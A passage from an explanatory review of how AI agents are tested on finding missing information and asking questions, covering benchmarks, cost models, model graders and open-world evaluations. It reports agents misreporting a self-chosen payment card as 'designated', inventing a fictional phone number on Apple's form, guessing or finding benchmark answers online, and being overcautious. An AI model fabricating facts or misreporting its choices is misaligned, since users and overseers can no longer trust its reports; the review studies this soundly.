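| GPT-6 Astra | 80.7% | 79.8% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 71.1% | 52.6% | 26% |
| HY4 | 71.1% | 59.6% | 16% |
| GPT-5.5 | 64.0% | 46.5% | 27% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 59.6% | 42.1% | 29% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.0% | 37.7% | 34% |

Kimi K3 and HY4 passed the same number of tasks, but HY4 had the facts more often. That seven-point difference could be chance, because each model tried each version only once. The difference between GPT-6 Astra and the rest is much too large to be chance.

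Xu and colleagues describe the ungrounded passes as guessing. Some probably were, but a pass also counts as ungrounded if the agent skipped a file that the designer wrongly considered necessary. Reading a sample of the ungrounded passes would show roughly how many were guesses.

Compared with the complete version of the same task, scores fell by an average of 19.2 points when facts were missing, 14.9 when facts conflicted and 27.6 when both problems were present. Irrelevant material didn't measurably lower scores. Across all the imperfect versions, agents made 14.4% to 71.5% more tool calls, depending on the model.

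In failed runs, each of the nine models requested fewer facts, on average, than the task needed. This may be partly because some runs stopped early for other reasons, before a question was due. The call gap showed no such pattern, as some agents failed after too many calls and others after too few.

The harder tasks are a poor test of how models handle missing information. Most models could hardly do them even with complete instructions, so withholding a fact could hardly lower their scores. GPT-6 Astra averaged 55.9 out of 100 on these tasks, and the next best model, GPT-5.5, averaged 15.0. GPT-6 Astra was also the only model that ever messaged the user. The harder tasks have no validated minimum number of steps, so there are no efficiency gaps for them.

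### Recall, precision and the cost of questions in AppWorld-UL

About half of EA-Bench's easier tasks are adapted from *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built from tasks in nine simulated apps, such as shopping, e-mail and music. Its 516 tasks require the agent to clarify a vague request, report that a request is impossible, or get approval before an action, and 210 of them combine these requirements. The simulated user has a list of questions with answers. A language model matches each message from the agent to that list and deflects any message that doesn't match.

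Recall and precision work as in HiL-Bench, with the listed questions in place of the planted gaps. A third measure, *deviation*, is the number of questions asked minus the number listed.

The main score requires a correct result and full recall, so a lucky guess fails. It leaves out precision because a task can have several valid solutions, and a question that isn't on the list may still be reasonable. The results support that choice. Among the agents that acted by writing code, Claude Opus 4.7 had the lowest precision of six models (59.9%) but also the highest recall (69.4%) and the highest success rate (48.6%). A score that weighted recall and precision equally would have ranked it lower.

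Chen and colleagues also plot success against the number of messages to the user and the dollar cost per task. Neither more messages nor more spending reliably led to better results. On failed tasks, agents asked anywhere from three questions too few to four too many.

GPT-5.5 succeeded on 41.8% of the tasks when it could ask, 78.1% when it had the user's knowledge from the start, and 12.8% when the user refused to answer. By the formula from the first section, it recovered 44% of the loss. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because only the run with questions required full recall. Recall is checked because some tasks can be passed without the withheld knowledge, as the 12.8% success rate shows.

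### Pricing a person's time against tokens

EA-Bench reports extra calls and extra requests separately, so a tester who wants a single score has to decide how many calls one request is worth. Comparing their costs in dollars gives a rough idea. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) reports 21,730 agent runs on nine benchmarks for about $40,000, or less than $2 each. If a colleague's time costs $60 an hour, a two-minute question costs $2, about as much as an average run. An agent should therefore usually search a good deal before it interrupts somebody.

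Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, make this precise. For one task, their total cost is

w × (time until done) + c × (searches) + κ × (questions sent) + η × (questions answered)

where w is the price of delay, c the price of a search in computing and tools, κ the price of notifying a person, and η the price of that person's answering time. If an agent finds the fact before the person gets to the question, it can withdraw the question and pay only for the notification.

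The model also describes how a search loses its appeal. Let p be the chance that the fact is written down anywhere, and α the chance that one search finds it if it is. After k failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

q(k) = pα(1 − α)ᵏ / (1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ)

Suppose there is a 50% chance that somebody recorded the discount, and each search would find it 60% of the time if it was recorded. The first search has a 30% chance of success, and with each failure the chance for the next search falls, to 17%, 8% and then 4%. If a search costs €0.20 and interrupting the account manager costs €3, a search is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 6.7%, so the agent should search up to three times before asking. If each search also delays the offer, costing another €0.30, the threshold rises to 16.7% and the agent should ask after two failed searches. EA-Bench would count those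 searches as waste whenever the discount turned out not to be recorded.

Wang and colleagues show that an agent can be better off asking sooner if it has other work to do, because the reply can arrive while it works. When several agents share one person, one agent's question also delays the others. In 864 simulated cases, a policy that estimated these delays had an average cost 18% to 31% lower than three common rules for when to ask. The model assumes that the agent knows p and α and that every answer is correct, so it is more useful for reasoning about prices than for choosing their values.

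Questions also differ in how much they annoy people. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, charge each question between one and three units:

cost = 1 + (1 − r/20) + (1 − v/10)

A language model rates how easy the question is to read (r, up to 20) and how valuable the answer is likely to be (v, up to 10). It should give a low v if the user has already answered the question or the agent could look up the answer. Asking the account manager what discount the client was promised might get r = 18 and v = 10, for a cost of 1.1. Asking for the list price, which is in the folder, might get r = 18 and v = 1, for a cost of 2.0.

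To test the formula, two annotators compared 60 pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions. Excluding ties, they judged the conversation with the higher cost more tiring 75% of the time. The value rating alone predicted their choices almost as well, at 73.6%, and question length hardly mattered. The study is small, but it suggests that people mind needless questions more than long ones.

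Zhang and colleagues then limited eight models to one, two or three questions per customer-service task. The limits cut the cost by 73%, 52% and 36%, and lowered the task score from 49.4 by 7.1, 4.0 and 2.8 points. Agents earn much of that score without asking anything, so the limits kept only 49%, 71% and 80% of what questions add. The three-question limit suits users who would give up more than about two points to avoid one unit of cost, and letting the agent ask freely suits everyone else.

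The same accounting distinguishes agents that ask good questions from agents that just ask many. On telecom tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions and gained 5.5 points, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. But this accounting covers only the questions that an agent asks. On shopping tasks, even agents with no limit learned just 31.1% of the requirements that the shopper had held back, so an agent can also do well on this measure by not asking enough. A tester therefore also needs to measure recall, the share of held-back requirements that the agent learned.

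### Whether to credit a stated assumption

Some agents that failed tasks in EA-Bench reported honestly what they had done. In the camping task, GPT-5.5 wrote "Sam's conditional pad pledge was not counted" and ordered four pads. GPT-6 Astra reported that it had excluded a pending revision to some figures and therefore hadn't created a task. By contrast, HY4 was supposed to pay with the card the user had chosen, but it picked one without asking and called it "the designated Discover card". All three failed without asking the user anything, though each had passed the complete version of the same task.

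I think these deserve different scores. HY4's message would mislead a user who trusted it. GPT-6 Astra's assumption is visible and takes a minute to fix. GPT-5.5's assumption is also visible, but the model had already spent the user's money, so the note helps only if the shop takes returns.

Whether stating an assumption is better than asking a question depends on how often the assumption is right and whether anybody reads it. Suppose asking takes two minutes of somebody's time, and a stated assumption is right 80% of the time and takes five minutes to correct when it is wrong. Stating the assumption then takes one minute on average, so it is better than asking. But if the reader overlooks the assumption half the time, one result in ten goes out with an error, which is far too many for a price offer.

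A test can handle this by letting the simulated user read the agent's draft and respond before anything irreversible happens. The tester then counts the correction and any harm already done against the agent. This is more lenient than Ask2Decide, which scores only the first plan, but a plan the agent has clearly labeled provisional is different from one it has submitted as final. A note that appears only after the purchase should receive little or no credit.

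### Letting a language model grade the work

A program can check which files an agent opened, but a reader has to judge whether a report states an assumption clearly. Testers usually give this job to a language model with a *rubric*, a list of specific criteria that a result either meets or doesn't. On EA-Bench's harder tasks, for example, GPT-5.5 applies the rubric, and the score is the weighted share of criteria met.

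*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models with human labels on 2,458 decisions about whether a criterion was met. Each score is the average of the accuracy on criteria that were met and the accuracy on criteria that weren't. On research reports, the best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 94.7, and the human annotators scored 94.5 against the final labels. On records of coding runs, which were about seven times as long, the best judge, GPT-5.4, scored 89.4 and the annotators 90.5. The best judges were therefore about as reliable as the annotators.

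Other studies also found that model judges usually agree with people. Agreement was 89.9% in *ShellBench* (2026), a test of everyday tasks, and 96% in *SkillForgeBench* (2026). In *SLR-Eval* (2026), a model agreed with a human reviewer 89.9% of the time, about as often as two reviewers agreed with each other (89.6%). Ning and colleagues found 93.9% agreement on how many needless requests an agent had made, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to penalize such requests automatically.

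The errors aren't evenly spread, however. In *ShellBench*, the judge passed 12 of the 76 criteria that people had failed (16%) but failed only 16 of the 202 that people had passed (8%). *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) reports that the most common disagreement was full credit for a criterion that people considered half met. If one agent really meets 60% of its criteria and another 40%, a judge with the *ShellBench* error rates would report about 62% and 46%, shrinking the gap from 20 points to 15. The weaker agent gains more because it has more failures for the judge to overlook. This calculation is only rough because the researchers balanced the *ShellBench* sample by verdict.

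Some errors are easy to reduce. When Peng and colleagues put four or five coding-run criteria into one request, every judge did worse, often by more than ten points. Judging the same criterion three to five times and taking the majority helped, but more votes added little, since repetition can't fix a mistake the judge makes every time. Judges also differ in strictness. GPT-5.4 tended to add requirements when it graded coding runs and to accept near misses in research reports. Scores from different judges therefore aren't comparable, even if both judges are accurate overall.

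A tester can often check the grounds of a result without a judge. *GroundEval* (2026) describes fixed rules that use only the observable record, not the agent's own account of its reasoning. The rules cover, for example, what evidence the agent could see and whether it had checked before reporting that something was absent. They can establish that an agent opened the price list, but not that it read the right line.

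## Long tasks in real settings

In most of the tests described so far, a designer chose which facts the agent would lack, made sure a source held each one, and wrote down the answers. Testers need that list of facts to calculate recall, and nobody has one for ordinary work. The analyst preparing the renewal offer might also need to know that another company is about to buy the client, which the person who planted the discount may never have considered.

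Developers can also train a model to find planted gaps. HiL-Bench tasks all have three to five gaps, so a model trained on enough of them could learn to ask roughly four questions whatever the request. This would raise its score but annoy users whose requests were complete.

Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that any benchmark task precise enough to score automatically is also precise enough to train for, so scores can rise without any improvement in the ability they are supposed to measure. Keeping some questions secret gives limited protection, because they often resemble the public ones.

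Kapoor and colleagues also argue that benchmarks can make agents look worse than they are. An agent may fail because a website shows it a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs out. Testers who run hundreds of tasks can't help every agent that gets stuck or spend thousands of dollars on each task. They therefore propose adding *open-world evaluations*, in which an agent does one or a few long, real tasks and people judge it mainly by reading the record of what it did.

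### What counts as an open-world evaluation

Kapoor and colleagues classify evaluations on five dimensions:

| Dimension | Typical benchmark | Open-world evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | A closed test environment | Live users, services or platforms |
| Complexity and duration | Minutes or hours of a person's work | Days or weeks |
| Number of tasks | A large set | One or a few |
| Human intervention | People only set up the environment | People may help with incidental obstacles |
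| Method of evaluation | One average score | Close reading of the agent's record |

No single dimension decides whether an evaluation counts as a long task in a real setting. Claude agents built a C compiler, a program that translates code into a form computers can run, in a closed environment for about $20,000. Kapoor and colleagues still count it because it was a single long task, people could step in, and they judged the work by its details.

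Evaluations that use long tasks in real settings have several acknowledged weaknesses. With only one or a few runs, luck can affect the results more than the difference between two agents does, so the results can't be used to rank models. Other teams can't repeat a run exactly, and changes to the web can affect the results, as they do in BrowseComp. An expert has to spend time judging the work, and any help that people give makes it harder to tell what the agent could do alone.

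A single run is especially weak evidence that an agent doesn't have a bad habit, such as inventing facts. If an agent invents a fact in a fifth of its runs, there is an 80% chance that one run won't show the habit, and about a one-in-three chance that five runs won't. But one recorded case is enough to show that the agent sometimes invents facts.

### An iPhone app and Apple's review

For their first experiment, Kapoor and colleagues had an agent build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They were less interested in the programming than in the steps around it, such as obtaining signing certificates, putting a privacy policy online and filling in Apple's questionnaires. The agent, Claude Opus 4.6 in the open-source harness OpenClaw, had a virtual Mac and accounts for e-mail, code hosting and Apple's developer program.

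The agent built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved the app ten days later. The run cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost $25, and the rest was spent checking whether Apple had made a decision.

The agent needed help five times. Four times, the cause was Apple's rules or the set-up. For example, Apple blocks simulated clicks on some security prompts, and the harness crashed once. The fifth time, the agent couldn't find the Apple credentials that the researchers had already given it. After a team member suggested reusing them, the agent found a stored access key in the expected place.

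The researchers found another error only when they read the record. Apple's review form required a phone number, and the agent entered one reserved for fictional use instead of asking for a real one.

The agent therefore asked for help with something it could have found itself, and made up information that it could have requested. A score based on publication alone would not show either error.

Kapoor and colleagues suspect their instructions contributed. They had told the agent that they were evaluating it and would count avoidable requests for help, which gave it a reason to invent the number. This would fit the LHAW experiment, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked fewer questions when told the user was very busy, but one run can't show the cause.

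They defend telling the agent about the evaluation by arguing that an agent that succeeds has shown the ability, whether or not it knew about the test. This argument is good for publishing an app but weaker for asking questions, because an agent may be able to ask and still not do so, and knowing that its questions are being counted may change how often it asks.

Most of the $975 spent on waiting went on checking for information too often. The researchers had set the agent to check every five minutes, or nearly 2,900 times in ten days, although learning of Apple's decision half an hour later would have done no harm. At the early rate of $35 an hour, the wait would have cost about $8,400. Without being told to, the agent handed the checks to helper agents and kept shorter notes, which cut the rate to $3 an hour. EA-Bench's call gap wouldn't reflect that saving, because it measures the number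 of calls, not how much text each one uses.

Apple's reviewers raised no objections, so the experiment didn't test whether the agent could work out what a dissatisfied reviewer wanted. The approval is also weak evidence of quality, since the app has a sound switch that does nothing.

### Research questions with no answer to look up

Sometimes the missing information doesn't exist until somebody produces it. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents in this situation with a method they call *shadow evaluation*. They gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers, one per paper, and had the papers' authors review the results like conference submissions. The questions were about the personas that language models adopt and how to detect that new data no longer resembles the data a model normally receives.

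The agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw and had six days, $3,000 for model use, computing time for experiments and access to the web. Apart from one bug in the harness, they solved every engineering problem themselves, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. But the original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

Much of the trouble came from the agents stopping their search too early. The agent on the persona question planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent dropped six approaches within 14 hours, with 110 hours left. Both rejected ideas after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data.

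An agent that gives up on an idea after a failed small test has learned very little about whether the idea works. Suppose an idea has a 50% chance of working, and a small test detects a working idea 30% of the time and never passes a bad one. After a failed test, the chance that the idea works is still 0.35 / 0.85, or 41%. If the agent instead ran a larger test that detected 90% of working ideas, a failure would reduce the chance to 9%.

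The agents also made poor use of information they already had. A second model reviewed each draft and never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds. It identified many of the faults that the authors later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of three outside review tools, and one agent never used its paid credit for the strongest.

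Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When the researchers repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex, that agent used up the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, which left little for a large test of the best one. It also repeated many of the other failures.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some core team members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. Still, both papers exceeded the conference's page limit and would have been rejected without review, so reviewer bias probably doesn't explain the outcome. Newer models may do better.

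### How much finding the long benchmarks require

A task can take a person days without requiring much search for missing facts. For *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), experienced professionals turned their own work into 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, which take an expert seven hours on average. On 220 of these tasks, other experts compared the models' work with the professional's without being told which was which. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with work rated at least as good as the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons, but that result is more than a year old.

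GDPval prompts give the full context, and the benchmark excludes work that depends on extensive unwritten knowledge or on communication between people. Both exclusions would probably rule out the renewal task.

Patwardhan and colleagues also tested prompts with less context. They cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find data in the files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse on the shorter prompts and had particular trouble working out the context.

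The cuts removed two kinds of detail, so this test doesn't isolate the ability to find information. An agent can find out which spreadsheet holds the figures, but not which layout a client prefers if that isn't in any file, and these agents had nobody to ask. Running the short prompts with a simulated client would show how much of the loss agents could recover by asking questions.

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,490 tasks, built with more than 250 professionals and based on projects that had taken them days or weeks. In the June 2026 results, the best set-up, GPT-5.5 in Codex, fully passed 24.0% of the public tasks and none of the 38 hardest.

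Missing facts explain little of this, because the agent gets its input files in a folder and reviewers check that each task provides enough context before they accept it. When Sun and colleagues classified the failures of Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, about three-quarters involved misunderstanding the task or choosing a poor approach. They attribute these failures to a lack of professional knowledge. An agent could look up some of that knowledge, so the benchmark does require finding information, but more about methods than about the facts of the case.

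The evaluation organization METR measures an agent's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the agent completes half the time. In an essay version of their paper, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues note that METR's tasks are defined in advance and run in closed environments, although METR also examines how agents succeed or fail.

A time horizon doesn't show how much of a task consists of finding things out. One task might take a person six hours because there is a lot of code to write, while another takes six hours because the person spends five of them finding out who is responsible for a database. An agent that can do the first might fail at the second.

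### What an agent's record can reveal

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) notes that most agent benchmarks report success rates, while fewer trace the causes of failure through the agent's record. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor and colleagues had a language model search 1,634 records from three benchmarks for particular kinds of behavior, then checked a sample of its findings by hand. One of the three, AssistantBench, tests agents on questions that require searching the web. Here are some of their findings, with one from a plastic-molding task in Agents' Last Exam:

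| Test | What the score showed | What the record showed |
|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | Correct answers | Some agents had guessed from common patterns instead of searching |
| AssistantBench | Correct answers | In eight cases, the agent had found the benchmark's own answers online |
| AssistantBench | No answer from Claude Opus 4.1 | The model had sometimes found the right information but wasn't sure it was enough |
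| Agents' Last Exam | 0.476 out of 1 | The agent had estimated some values instead of taking them from the simulation |

The benchmark's instruction not to guess made Claude Opus 4.1 too cautious to accept the evidence it had. It scored the same as an agent that never found the right page, although that agent would need to search better rather than accept evidence more readily.

The record of a run can also show that a failure wasn't the agent's fault. In about 40% of the failed runs on these benchmarks, the agent met at least one obstacle in the test itself, such as a crashing browser or an unavailable file. The score alone doesn't distinguish an agent that couldn't open the price list from one that never tried to.

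Reading records is slow, however, because the record of a long run can contain hundreds of millions of tokens, and even careful readers miss things. Readers who agree about what happened may still disagree about why. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't settle whether their agents lacked creativity, judged badly or became stuck on an early idea.

A team can estimate how many information failures it has missed by having two people read the same record separately. Suppose one finds 12 failures, the other finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The first reader caught 6 of the second reader's 10, which suggests that the first reader catches about 60% of all failures. If 12 is 60% of the total, there are about 20. Together the readers found 16, so by this estimate they missed about four. The true number is likely to be higher, because some failures are hard for anyone to spot.

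### Checking real tasks and planted gaps against each other

Kapoor and colleagues suggest using open-world evaluations to find out what agents still can't do, then building benchmarks from the results. The case of the invented phone number would make a good benchmark task. A designer could recreate Apple's form, withhold the number, and add a simulated person who knows it and can answer the agent's questions.

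In half of 100 runs, the agent would be told that avoidable questions count against it. If it invented the number in 30 of those 50 runs but in only 10 of the other 50, the instruction would clearly be part of the cause. The original run couldn't show this, and building and submitting the app 100 times would have cost about $2,500, not counting any waiting.

Real tasks can also show whether a score on planted gaps predicts how an agent behaves in real projects. On the HiL-Bench leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra's score is about double GPT-5.6 Sol's. If the benchmark measures a general readiness to ask, GPT-6 Astra should also invent fewer facts than GPT-5.6 Sol in a real project.

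Even with one project per model, testers can compare many decisions about whether to ask or guess, such as one for each required field on Apple's forms. Comparing 50 of these decisions would be more informative than comparing two published apps. The decisions aren't independent, though, because an agent that invents one value may be more likely to invent the next, so testers would still need several projects.

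Testers could also use real records to decide which gaps to plant. They could count the kinds of facts that agents lacked across a few dozen projects, producing something like Venolia's table of developers' questions, and then plant each kind of gap in proportion to how often it occurred.

A tester can plant a gap even in a real project. In the app experiment, for example, the researchers could have decided in advance which countries the app should be sold in and left this out of the instructions. They would then have known at least one question the agent ought to ask. They could also have used the gap to check the people reading the record, because readers who overlooked it probably overlooked others.

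People who help an agent during a real project should keep the same kind of record as a simulated respondent. Kapoor and colleagues recommend documenting when, why and how anyone steps in. For a test of finding information, the record should also include the exact words used. The suggestion to reuse the old credentials revealed that the agent already had what it needed, which gave away more than no reply would have but less than stating where the key was.

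They also recommend having a second agent monitor the first in real time. The monitor might have caught the invented phone number before it reached Apple. As the incidents at Anthropic showed, it would be useful wherever an agent can act on real sites.

Finally, Kapoor and colleagues recommend publishing the records so that other researchers can check the analysis, and they released their own from the app experiment. But later agents can also learn from a published record which facts a task requires and where the previous agent went wrong, so testers who want to measure how well agents find information will need a new project each time.
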